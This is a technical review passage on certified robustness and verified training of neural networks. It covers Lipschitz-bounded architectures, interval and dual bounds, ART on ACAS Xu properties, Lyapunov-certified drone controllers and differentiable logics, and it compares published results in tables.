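If one function stretches distances by at most a factor of L₁ and the next by at most L₂, together they stretch them by at most L₁L₂. A linear layer stretches distances by at most its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can lengthen any vector, and a ReLU stretches them by at most 1. Multiplying these numbers over all the layers gives an upper bound on how much the whole network can stretch distances.

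The bound is loose because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the second halves x₁ and doubles x₂. Each layer has a norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the input unchanged, which gives a constant of 1. The certified radius would therefore be four times too small.

Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that the product was 39.9 times the true constant in an ordinarily trained network. They approximated the true constant by the steepest slope they could find, so the real ratio may be smaller. The median certified radius in that network was 0.012, which covers little more than changing a few pixels by 1/255 of their range. As with interval bounds, the remedy is to train the network so that the easily computed bound becomes tight.

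### Putting the bound into the loss

Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2 · cL to every logit except the correct one during training, where c is the radius they want to certify and L is the network's Lipschitz constant. The ordinary loss then stays high until the correct class leads by enough for a certificate. They estimate L with power iteration, which repeatedly applies a layer to a vector until the vector settles in the direction the layer stretches most. The weights change little between training steps, so one iteration per step is enough, and this adds about as much computation as one more image per batch. Only the final certificate needs a true upper bound on L, which can be computed once for all inputs.

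This training raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02 and cut the estimated excess in the product from 39.9 to 1.42. On a 16-layer network for photographs of house numbers, the median radius was only 0.029, and a version that reached 0.08 had 86% accuracy, compared with 98% for ordinary training. Penalising the weight norms alone worked even less well, because batch normalisation can scale the values back up.

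Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, build the certificate into the network as an extra class meaning "not certified". For a chosen radius ε and a predicted class j, its logit is the largest value over the other classes i of

y_i + K_ij · ε,

where K_ij bounds how fast the margin between j and i can change. In the example with logits 1.0 and 0.4 and K_ij = √2, the extra logit is 0.82 at ε = 0.3, so the prediction stands. At ε = 0.5 it is 1.11, and "not certified" wins. Since this class is never the correct label, ordinary training on the enlarged network already penalises predictions that lack a certificate.

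The resulting network, called a GloRo net, has a guarantee over the whole input space. If it certifies at radius ε/2, no two inputs within ε of each other can receive different ordinary classes. Otherwise the point halfway between them, which is within ε/2 of both, would need to have both classes. A GloRo net can meet this condition without giving every input the same class because it abstains near its decision boundaries.

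Leino and colleagues prove that using one constant for all inputs need not reduce how many points can be certified, even though a network can be steep in some places and flat around the data. If a classifier is robust within ε at each of a finite set of points, any two points with different classes are more than 2ε apart. One can therefore draw a boundary halfway between the classes and use the distance to it as the score. This score has a slope of 1 almost everywhere and exceeds ε at every point in the set. The proof doesn't cover new points or show whether training can find such a function.

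With their training, the computed constant on CIFAR-10 was 15.8 and the steepest slope they found was 11.0, so the bound is at most 1.44 times too large. But the steepest slopes near individual images averaged only 3.7, which suggests that using a single constant for all images still makes the certified radius smaller than it could be.

Leino and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. BCP, by Lee and co-authors, uses a separate constant around each image.

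| Method | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Training time | Time to certify 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo | 77.0% | 58.4% | 1.5 hours | 0.4 seconds |
| BCP | 65.7% | 51.3% | 2.6 hours | 5.8 seconds |
| Wong and Kolter | 60.1% | 50.9% | 8.6 hours | 42 minutes |
| Randomized smoothing | 74.1% | 64.2% | As ordinary training | 10 hours |

Smoothing certified more images than GloRo, but its guarantees hold only with high probability. On MNIST at radius 1.58, however, GloRo certified 62.8% of images and smoothing 59.1%.

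### Why ReLU suits these networks badly

The alternative is to build every layer so that it cannot expand distances, which keeps the network's Lipschitz constant at or below 1 throughout training. Orthogonal matrices are the natural choice for the linear layers because they preserve the length of every vector. Their product also has norm 1, so the bound for the linear part is exact.

It is easy to reach a Lipschitz constant of 1 by making the network too flat, but this shrinks the margins. The certified radius is calculated as if the margin fell at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary. If the margin falls half as fast, the certified radius is at most half the true one. A good 1-Lipschitz network should therefore have a slope of 1 almost everywhere, like the distance function in Leino and colleagues' proof.

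*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves that if each weight matrix in an ordinary ReLU network has norm at most 1, the network can have slope 1 almost everywhere only if the function it computes is linear. Every ReLU that affects the output must stay active, because an inactive one has slope 0 and loses part of the signal. A ReLU that is always active passes its input through unchanged, so the network is linear. When Anil and colleagues trained ReLU networks with this limit on the weights, most activations became positive, and the networks lost much of their ability to compute nonlinear functions.

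The absolute value function illustrates the loss. A network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with first-layer weights (1, −1) and second-layer weights (1, 1). Each layer has norm √2, so both must be divided by √2 to meet the limit of 1, and the network then computes |x|/2.

Sorting activations avoid the loss because they only rearrange values, which keeps their overall length the same. The simplest, MaxMin, takes a pair of values and returns the larger followed by the smaller. If the first layer outputs x/√2 and −x/√2, MaxMin returns |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. A second layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 then gives exactly |x|, and both layers have norm 1. GroupSort sorts larger groups in the same way, and Anil and colleagues prove that networks with it can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function. Leino and colleagues also found that MaxMin worked better than ReLU in GloRo nets. *Lipschitz Continuity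 in Deep Learning*, a review from July 2026, still presents GroupSort as the answer to this problem.

The difficulty comes from combining ReLU with a plain stack of layers. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that certain residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with ReLUs. For example, the layer x + 2 · ReLU(−x) equals |x|. Multiplying norms would give this layer a bound of 3, so proving that it is 1-Lipschitz requires treating the input and the correction together.

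### Block reflectors and logit annealing

Orthogonal convolutions are harder to build than orthogonal matrices because making each filter orthogonal doesn't make the convolution orthogonal. Trockman and Kolter solved this in 2021 with a Fourier transform, which turns a convolution that wraps around the image's edges into a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency. The convolution is orthogonal if each of those matrices is orthogonal.

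Two other designs, SOC and LOT, compute their orthogonal layers by approximation. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* that LOT's procedure can fail, for instance with a common choice of initial weights, and produce a layer that isn't orthogonal. Any certificate that assumes a constant of 1 may then be false.

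Their block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer uses an exact formula instead:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V is an unrestricted matrix with more rows than columns. W reverses the part of a vector that lies in the directions spanned by V's columns and leaves the rest alone, so it cannot change the length. For V = (1, 1), it sends (3, 1) to (−1, −3). A single layer can only reflect, but two reflections can make a rotation, so a deep network is less restricted. V can also be much smaller than W, which saves memory and time.

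The second part of the method is a loss function. A 1-Lipschitz network has a limited ability to separate classes, so it cannot give every image a large margin. Lai and colleagues' logit annealing loss is

−T · (1 − p)^β · log p,

where p is the probability of the correct class after subtracting an offset from its logit and dividing all the logits by a temperature T. The offset makes the network earn a margin, and the factor (1 − p)^β reduces the weight of images that already have one. With β = 2, an image at p = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.01, compared with 0.25 for one at p = 0.5. This is the opposite of the bias towards easy images that Sun and colleagues criticised in smoothing.

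On CIFAR-100, the new loss raised the median certified radius from 0.258 to 0.284. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, it raised the larger network's certified accuracy from 70.2% to 70.6% at a radius of 36/255 but lowered it from 43.0% to 42.5% at 108/255. One would expect some drop at large radii, because the method stops increasing margins once they are large.

The loss also contributed more than the BRO layer on ImageNet. An earlier design, LiResNet, certified 35.3% of images at 36/255. Adding the loss raised this to 36.6%, changing the pooling layer raised it to 37.1%, and using the BRO layer raised it to 37.6%.

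Lai and colleagues also compared layers on CIFAR-10, using the same loss and overall design with 4 million extra training images from a diffusion model. The BRO network certified 78.3% of test images at 36/255. A network whose layers were only penalised for large norms certified 78.1%, or 20 fewer images out of 10,000. Building the limit into the layers and penalising violations worked about equally well in this test. The extra images made a much larger difference, since the BRO network certified only 70.6% without them.

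### Scaling to billions of parameters

Most of these networks had fewer than 100 million parameters, partly because keeping the layers orthogonal takes so much computation. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scale the approach to 2 billion parameters. Instead of constructing an orthogonal matrix from an unrestricted one at every step, they start with an orthogonal matrix X and rotate it:

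X ← X · exp(A),

where A is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. The exponential of such a matrix is always orthogonal. It normally takes a lot of computation, but large networks train with small steps, and for the smallest steps I + A + A²/2 is close enough. In two dimensions, a rotation of 0.03 radians computed this way lengthens vectors by only about one part in ten million. These errors accumulate, so after each pass through the data Hu and colleagues replace X with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

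LipNeXt also removes the convolutions. It argues that a filter that works on one channel at a time preserves all lengths only if it has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1, and that such a filter just shifts the image. The proof has a gap, because on an image three pixels wide, the weights 1/3, −2/3 and −2/3 also preserve lengths. The claim holds when the image is at least about twice as wide and high as the filter, which covers most practical cases. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, some in each of four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%. Its activation function takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels, which worked slightly better than MaxMin.

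The main results of the two papers are as follows. "Generated images" means extra training images from a diffusion model.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Standard | 36/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRO | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
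| CIFAR-10 | BRO | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | BRO | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% | 19.6% |
| ImageNet | BRO | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | 21.6% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% | – |

Hu and colleagues claim a 3-point improvement for LipNeXt on ImageNet at a radius of 36/255. That holds against the BRO network trained without generated images, but the BRO network trained with them is only half a point behind LipNeXt and has about a twentieth of the parameters. The clearest evidence for the architecture itself comes from two CIFAR-10 networks of similar size (64 and 68 million parameters), where LipNeXt leads by 0.6 points at the small radius and 3.4 at the large one.

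Larger networks reach higher certified accuracy if there is enough training data. On 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, doubling the width twice raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 26.2% and then to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off, but increasing the depth from 64 to 128 layers did not help. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, the 256-million-parameter network had higher certified accuracy than the smaller one at radius 36/255 but lower at 108/255. Hu and colleagues report that overfitting reduced certified accuracy in even larger networks.

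Training the 2-billion-parameter network remained practical, with one pass through ImageNet taking the equivalent of 17.8 minutes on a machine with eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for the much smaller BRO network.

At radius 1 on full ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt certified 22.4% of images, against 14.2% for LiResNet, the only earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison. Smoothing is still well ahead at such radii, since Salman and colleagues certified 28% even at radius 2. LipNeXt's advantage is that each certificate is deterministic and needs only one run of the network.

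### Distance-based networks

A Euclidean certificate is less useful when an attacker may change every pixel slightly. On CIFAR-10, a guarantee against changes of up to 2/255 in every pixel value requires a Euclidean radius just above 108/255. The best LipNeXt network can therefore provide this guarantee for at most 55.8% of images, compared with 65.08% for AD-CERT.

One could instead limit each layer's expansion in the largest-change norm. The absolute weights of each neuron in a linear layer may then add up to at most 1, so a neuron that depends equally on d inputs can give each a weight of at most 1/d. Suppose the neuron has to detect whether any of 3,072 inputs has changed from 0 to 1. A single change moves its output by at most 1/3,072, while the maximum of the inputs moves by 1. MaxMin can compute the maximum by comparing inputs in pairs, but this takes 12 rounds.

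*Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) replaces the usual weighted sum with a distance. Apart from an added constant, each neuron computes

max over i of |x_i − w_i|.

If every input changes by at most ε, each term changes by at most ε, and so does the maximum. The whole network is therefore 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm whatever its weights are, so they don't need to be constrained or repaired during training. Each logit can move by at most ε, so the certified radius is half the margin, or 0.3 for a margin of 0.6.

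*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that standard Lipschitz networks have fundamental limits in this norm. A two-layer network of distance neurons can represent any function of true-or-false inputs, but a shallow GroupSort network cannot. The paper's design, SortNet, includes both types as special cases. Each neuron shifts its inputs, sorts their absolute values, and takes a weighted sum in which the absolute weights add up to at most 1. Putting all the weight on the largest value gives a distance neuron, while spreading the weight makes the output depend on the other values too.

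The June 2026 comparison in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* lists SortNet at 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about four and a half points above the best ReLU network. The newer losses had gained only about half a point over well-tuned interval training. The persistent limit near 35% therefore seems to come partly from the ReLU architecture, and a better loss alone may not remove it.

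## Proving a safety property over a whole input region during training

An interval pass works the same way whether the input box is a small ball around a photograph or a large set of aircraft encounters, so researchers can reuse most of certified training for general properties. They add to the loss an upper bound on the worst violation over the property's region A, and train until that bound reaches zero.

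Safety properties are hard to prove during training because their input regions can be large. Robustness researchers can pick a smaller radius when the bounds are too loose, but the region is part of a safety property's definition. For example, Properties 1 and 2 of ACAS Xu cover every bearing and heading of a distant, slow intruder, so two of the five inputs range over a full circle. One pass over a box that large usually gives a very loose bound. Splitting the region into smaller boxes and bounding each one separately gives tighter bounds. If the property holds on every box and the boxes together cover the region, it holds on the whole region.

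### Which input to split

The two-unit network from the section on interval bounds shows how splitting helps. Its margin is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) minus ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and at radius 0.15 both inputs range from 0.35 to 0.65. A single interval pass fails to prove that the margin is positive, although its true minimum is 0.2. The table shows the effect of halving the range of one input.

| Piece | First unit at most | Second unit at least | Bound on the margin |
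|---|---|---|---|
| Whole box | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| x₁ from 0.35 to 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| x₁ from 0.5 to 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| x₂ from 0.35 to 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| x₂ from 0.5 to 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.2 |

Splitting the box along x₁ proves the property, but splitting it along x₂ leaves one piece with the same bound as the whole box. The bound on the whole box combines a high x₁ in the first unit with a low x₁ in the second, which cannot both occur at once, and splitting x₁ narrows the gap between these two values. Splitting x₂ doesn't help because a low x₂ is the worst case for both units. In this network, the bound on any piece that keeps the full range of x₂ is 0.2 − w, where w is the width of the piece along x₁, so each further halving of x₁'s range halves the remaining error.

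Durand (2025), in *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability*, gives a similar toy example, where splitting one input tightens the output range from [0, 22] to [2, 20]. The usual rules for choosing which input to split are to take the one with the widest range, or the one with the largest product of gradient and width. The first rule gives a tie between x₁ and x₂ here, because their ranges are equally wide. Durand instead chooses using information from the bounds, and applies the method to networks that are already trained and have few inputs.

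### Predictor-verifier training

An early attempt at training for general properties tightened the bounds without splitting. Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, consider properties of the form

c · f(x) + d ≤ 0 for every x in A,

where c and d are fixed numbers chosen to express the rule. Property 1 of ACAS Xu, which keeps one score on the good side of a threshold, has this form directly. Property 3 forbids "clear of conflict" from having the best score, which in the original networks is the lowest. It fits after adding a layer that computes the minimum of the four turn scores, which must lie below the score for "clear of conflict".

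Their bound comes from duality. In the two-unit network, let z₁ and z₂ be the values that enter the two ReLUs. The violation is ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), the negative of the margin. Interval analysis lets z₁ and z₂ vary independently of the inputs that produce them. The dual bound also allows this, but adds a price for any mismatch:

ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + λ₁ (z₁ − (x₁ − x₂)) + λ₂ (z₂ − (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)).

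The added terms vanish when z₁ and z₂ match the inputs, so for any λ₁ and λ₂, the maximum of this expression over the interval limits is at least the true worst violation. Setting λ₁ = λ₂ = 0 gives the interval bound of 0.1. Setting λ₁ = −0.5 and λ₂ = 1 gives −0.05, which proves the property without a split. A poor choice such as λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 gives 0.4, a valid but useless bound.

Any choice of λ gives a valid bound, so a neural network can choose it. Dvijotham and colleagues train a second network, the verifier, to predict good values of λ from the activations of the first, the predictor. Both networks train on a mixture of the ordinary loss and the dual bound, so the verifier learns to tighten the bound and the predictor becomes easier to verify. This avoids solving an optimisation problem for every example at every training step.

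Dvijotham and colleagues presented the method as general but tested it only on robustness. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.03, it reached 26.7% certified accuracy and 48.6% standard accuracy, which they believed was the first nontrivial certified result on that dataset. The learned verifier contributed little on CIFAR-10. In a separate comparison, the best verifier network certified 29.2% of the images, while fixing every λ at zero, which gives plain intervals, certified 27.8%. Later that year, Gowal and colleagues published interval training with a careful schedule, which did better than either.

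The design also suits robustness better than a rule like property 3. Predicting λ saves time because thousands of training images pose similar problems. A safety property poses a single problem for its whole region, so there are no similar problems to share work between unless the region is split into many pieces.

### ART

ART, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2019 and revised in 2020, does the splitting during training. It takes a set of properties and a set of labelled examples, and repeats the following steps:

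1. Bound the network's outputs on every piece of the input region, and find the largest distance from these bounded outputs to the allowed set B.
2. Add up the distances to get a correctness loss, and compute the ordinary loss on the examples.
3. Stop if the correctness loss is zero and the ordinary loss is below a chosen limit.
4. Otherwise, take a gradient step on the sum of the two losses.
5. Halve the k pieces with the largest distances, and start again.

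The radar network from the first section shows why the method needs both the ordinary loss and the splitting. Its hidden unit h₁ lies between 0.25 and 6.25, h₂ lies between 0 and 4.5, and the interval bound on the violation is 11.875. Suppose we train only to lower this bound, without splitting, and change only the last layer's weights, with a step size of 0.1. Three gradient steps bring the bound to 4.66, then 0.60, then −0.31, which proves the property. But the score for "report" now exceeds the score for "ignore" by 1.25h₁ + 0.7h₂, which is never negative, so the network no longer scores "ignore" higher for any object, including those that the rule doesn't cover.

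The ordinary loss works against this kind of solution, and splitting the input region makes it less necessary. The bound is closer to the true violation on smaller pieces, so training changes the network less in response to violations that no input can cause. In their 2019 experiments, Lin and colleagues found that training on the unsplit region often reduced accuracy substantially. Splitting the region into up to 5,000 pieces before training gave many networks higher accuracy than ordinary training did.

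ART scores each input by multiplying the width of its range by the gradient of the correctness loss with respect to that range, then cuts the piece along the input with the highest score. The score is only a rough guide. In the two-unit network, shifting the limits of x₁ has the same total effect on the bound as shifting the limits of x₂, so the inputs would tie if the score added up the effects of both limits. A bad cut wastes computation but cannot lead to a false proof, because the two halves still cover the original piece.

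The 2020 version used DeepPoly, a linear relaxation, in place of plain intervals. Lin and colleagues applied it to all 45 ACAS Xu networks, starting from the existing weights where available. The original training data are not public, so the team sampled 10,000 training points and 5,000 test points uniformly from the input space. They used the original networks to label these points, so "accuracy" here means agreement with those networks.

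| Networks | Splitting | Proved safe | Mean accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 counted as unsafe | Yes | 100% | 96.10% | 90.38% |
| 36 counted as unsafe | No | 94.44% | 94.45% | 87.88% |
| 9 already safe | Yes | 100% | 96.25% | 93.82% |
| 9 already safe | No | 88.89% | 94.29% | 86.32% |

ART succeeded on every network, taking just over a minute each on average. Splitting was usually unnecessary. Judging by the percentages, training without it succeeded on 34 of the 36 networks and 8 of the 9. In the 2019 experiments, which used eight networks with various combinations of properties, training without splitting failed on two. ART needed 2,836 pieces for one of these, which had to satisfy properties 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 together. Another network needed only one piece. The value of splitting apparently depends a great deal on the property.

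The accuracy figures probably make the method look better than it is. In 2019, Lin and colleagues warned that the original networks overwhelmingly answer "clear of conflict", so a network that always gave this answer could look accurate and would satisfy some of the properties. They avoided the problem by sampling the five advisories equally often. With these balanced samples, ordinary training reached only about 69% accuracy on the hardest networks. The 2020 version returned to uniform sampling, so its average accuracy of 96% is weaker evidence of performance in the rare encounters where the aircraft has to turn.

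### When the loss does not reach zero

ART's guarantee holds only if the correctness loss reaches zero, and nothing ensures that it will. The architecture alone provides no guarantee, and the next gradient step could break a property that holds now, although Lin and colleagues call their networks correct by construction. Mell and colleagues objected to this weakness.

Training can stall before every property is proved, as it did on the Collision Detection benchmark, which has 500 properties and six inputs describing two vehicles on curved paths. After 100 passes through the data, ART had settled in a local minimum with 481 properties proved, while the benchmark's original network satisfied 328. Accuracy fell from 99.87% to 96.83%. Without splitting, ART proved only 420 properties and accuracy fell to 86.3%. The 481 proofs are still valid because the loss is a sum of separate terms, and a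 property holds if all of its terms are zero. The status of the other 19 properties is unknown.

If a safety property remains unproved on some pieces of the input region, it may be false there, or the pieces may still be too large for a proof. A complete verifier can determine which after training, and later work uses one for the final proof.

### Controllers that provably settle

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies certified training to neural networks that control physical systems, such as a drone that has to hover. The goal is to prove that the system returns to its resting state from anywhere in a region around that state. The proof has to account for repeated decisions, because the controller acts at every step.

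A Lyapunov function V reduces this to a property of a single step. V measures something like energy. It is zero at the resting state and positive everywhere else. Let x be the current state, x′ the next state under the controller, and B the box of states under study. For every x in B with V(x) below a threshold ρ, the method has to prove that

V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x), and x′ lies in B,

where κ is a small positive constant. After such a step, the new state is still in the box and its energy is still below ρ, so the condition applies again. The energy therefore shrinks by at least the same factor at every step. With κ = 0.01, for example, less than 1% of it remains after 500 steps. The states in B with V(x) < ρ form the proven region, from which the system always settles.

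CT-BaB trains the controller and V together. For each piece of the box, it computes a linear-relaxation bound on the violation and penalises the bound if it is positive. It also adds a lightly weighted loss at the worst state an attack finds. A third term rewards a large proven region, because otherwise training could satisfy the condition by making V exceed ρ almost everywhere, which would leave almost no states where the condition has to be proved.

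CT-BaB starts training from a uniform grid and, after each pass, halves every piece on which it cannot yet prove the property. It tries splitting the piece along each input and keeps the split whose two halves have the lowest total loss. In the two-unit network, the loss from the bounds would be zero after splitting x₁ and 0.1 after splitting x₂, so CT-BaB would correctly choose x₁. Trying every split takes more computation per piece than ART's score, but is practical with at most eight inputs.

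CT-BaB does not need every piece to have zero loss. In the experiments, training left up to 6% of the pieces unproved, and a complete verifier, α,β-CROWN, then split these further until it had proved the whole condition. The verifier can start from the pieces that training produced, so it does not have to repeat the same splits.

The table below compares CT-BaB with an earlier method by Yang and co-authors, which trains on individual counterexamples and so doesn't tighten the verifier's bounds. "Output feedback" means that the controller must estimate the state from sensor readings, and the estimation errors count as extra inputs. The last column gives the volume of CT-BaB's proven region as a fraction of the box's volume.

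| System | Inputs | Verification, earlier method | Verification, CT-BaB | Growth of proven region | Share of box proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 33 seconds | 1.8 seconds | 2.1 times | 88% |
| Pendulum, output feedback | 4 | 94 seconds | 5.3 seconds | 2.0 times | 52% |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 hours | 49 seconds | 16 times | 1.0% |
| 2D quadrotor, output feedback | 8 | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 164 times | 0.1% |

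The 0.8-hour verification time on the largest system depends on reusing the pieces from training. Without them, the verifier had not finished after 12 hours. CT-BaB also takes longer to train, so the total time on this system fell from about 9.0 to 2.8 hours, a factor of three rather than the factor of eleven for verification alone. On the 2D quadrotor without output feedback, the total rose from 1.24 to 1.51 hours, but the proven region was much larger.

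The factor of 164 is a ratio of volumes in eight dimensions. It corresponds to making the region about 1.9 times as wide in every direction, which is still a substantial improvement. The proven region fills only about a thousandth of the box, partly because even the largest ellipsoid that fits inside an eight-dimensional box fills just 1.6% of it.

The networks are also tiny, with eight neurons in each hidden layer of the controller. The proof covers an exact mathematical model of the drone, including its mass and sensors, but a real drone in a gust of wind deviates from that model.

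### Certificates for systems with random disturbances

Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, allow for random disturbances by proving a lower limit on the probability that the system reaches a goal before it enters an unsafe set. Their certificate is again a function V, which must satisfy four conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 on the starting states.
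- V is at least β on the unsafe states.
- Outside the goal and the unsafe set, V is always falling on average.

Under these conditions, the system reaches the goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/β. This is because a nonnegative quantity that starts at 1 or less and falls on average has probability at most 1/β of ever reaching β. A 95% guarantee therefore needs β = 20.

The last condition is harder to bound than anything in ART, because the average rate of change depends on V's first and second derivatives. ReLU networks lack these derivatives at their kinks, so Kong and colleagues use smooth activations. They write the rate of change as a larger network that shares V's weights, and pass intervals through it. Training then follows the same pattern as ART. The loss adds up the bounded violations over all the pieces, and a loss of zero proves the certificate. The method splits the worst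 pieces and, to save memory, merges neighbouring pieces that satisfy a condition by a comfortable margin.

Kong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If some weights satisfy all the conditions strictly, the loss for those weights tends to zero as the pieces shrink, provided the bounds tighten as well. Loose bounds therefore cannot prevent such a certificate indefinitely. The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent will find such weights, or that the necessary pieces will fit in memory.

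The method trained a controller along with its certificate for each of four systems, including a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft moving from near-hover to forward flight. Each controller has a proven success probability of at least 95%, and all of them succeeded in every simulation. These systems had only two or three state variables, and training for the aircraft took almost 23 hours.

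### How the number of pieces grows

Kong and colleagues measured the effect of dimension using geometric Brownian motion, a family of systems whose equations keep the same form as variables are added. The task was to prove a 95% success probability for a given system, without training a controller.

| State variables | Pieces | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
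| 4 | 61,228 | 1.2 hours |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

Each extra variable multiplied the number of pieces by about 6 to 12. This is still much better than an earlier method that splits only after training. That method used 92,911 pieces for two variables and ran out of memory on three.

Training on bounds can greatly reduce the number of pieces, but that number still grows exponentially with the number of inputs split. Halving every input once gives 32 pieces for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and 256 for the quadrotor with output feedback. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the number of pieces would have 925 digits. A few splits are enough if a few inputs cause most of the looseness in the bounds, as x₁ does in the two-unit network, but in an image the looseness usually comes from many pixels at once. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only low-dimensional systems,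 and suggest splitting on the network's internal activations as well as its inputs.

For higher dimensions, Kong and colleagues give up the full proof and check the conditions only at randomly sampled states. They first train V in any convenient way, then adjust its last layer so that every sampled state satisfies the conditions and β is as large as possible. This is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. To ensure, with confidence 1 − δ, that the conditions fail on at most a fraction ε of the states, it is enough to draw

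N ≥ 2 (ln(1/δ) + m) / ε

samples, where m is the number of weights in the last layer. The number of state variables does not appear in the formula. With a million samples, a ten-variable system took 94 seconds, and the conditions can fail on at most 0.013% of the states under the sampling distribution, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹.

The sampled guarantee is much weaker than it looks because it bounds how much of the state space could break the conditions, which does not by itself bound the probability of an accident. The same run reports a success probability of 0.999994, but this figure is valid only if the conditions also hold on the remaining 0.013% of the state space. A system can pass through a tiny region on its way to the goal, and if V rises there on average, the argument that bounds the probability of reaching the unsafe set fails.

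## Training on counterexamples and logical formulas, then verifying

ART and CT-BaB need bounds over the whole input region during training. Other methods train without bounds. Engineers state the rule they need as a logical formula, the network trains on inputs that break it, and a verifier looks for a proof afterwards. As with the mixtures of attacks and bounds, the training loss doesn't have to be sound. This approach is attractive because a formula can nest "and" and "or" to any depth or compare two runs of the network, without anyone having to derive a new bound for it.

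If the verifier finds a counterexample, the developers retrain and verify again. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, call this the continuous verification cycle. They assume that retraining will be necessary, and their results support this assumption. On their ordinarily trained image classifiers, the verifier proved robustness for at most 1.5% of images.

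### Turning a formula into a loss

A formula is either true or false, but gradient descent needs a number that falls as the network gets closer to obeying the rule. A differentiable logic supplies one by replacing each part of the formula with an arithmetic operation. The best-known example is DL2, which Fischer, Balunovic and colleagues (2019) introduced in *DL2*. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, give its translation:

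- "a ≤ b" becomes max(a − b, 0),
- "P and Q" becomes the sum of their losses,
- "P or Q" becomes the product of their losses.

In DL2, a loss of zero means true, so "and" is the sum of two losses, which is zero only if both are zero, and "or" is their product, which is zero if either one is. DL2 has no operation for "not", which Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues attribute to its lack of negative values (*Logic of Differentiable Logics*, 2023). The user instead rewrites "not (a ≤ b)" as "b < a".

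For example, property 3 of ACAS Xu requires that "clear of conflict" not have the best score. If the scores are reversed so that the highest is best, its score must be no higher than that of at least one turn (weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right). This version allows ties, but DL2 handles strict inequalities with an extra penalty for equal scores. Suppose "clear of conflict" scores 0.9 and the turns score as follows.

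| Turn | Score | Shortfall | Fall in loss per unit of extra score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak left | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.016 |
| Weak right | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.040 |
| Strong left | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.010 |
| Strong right | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.080 |

The loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.008. The last column gives the product of the other three shortfalls, so training pushes hardest on strong right, the turn with the smallest shortfall. If another turn would be better for the aircraft, the network has to learn that from the ordinary loss.

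This calculation covers a single input. To handle "for every input in A", training runs an attack that searches the region for the input with the highest logical loss, then lowers a weighted average of that loss and the ordinary loss. In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) found that the weighting was difficult to tune and significantly influenced how well the logics worked.

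### What a low loss means

Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, call a logical loss sound if a low value guarantees that the network satisfies the formula, and complete if every network that satisfies the formula has a low loss. DL2 meets both conditions only if "low" means exactly zero. They object that training never reaches exactly zero in practice. This is slightly overstated, because DL2's loss is exactly zero at any single input that obeys the rule, but small positive losses are hard to interpret. If all four turns fell short by 0.3, the loss would be 0.0081, almost the same as in the example, but some turn would have to gain 0.3 rather than 0.1 to satisfy the rule.

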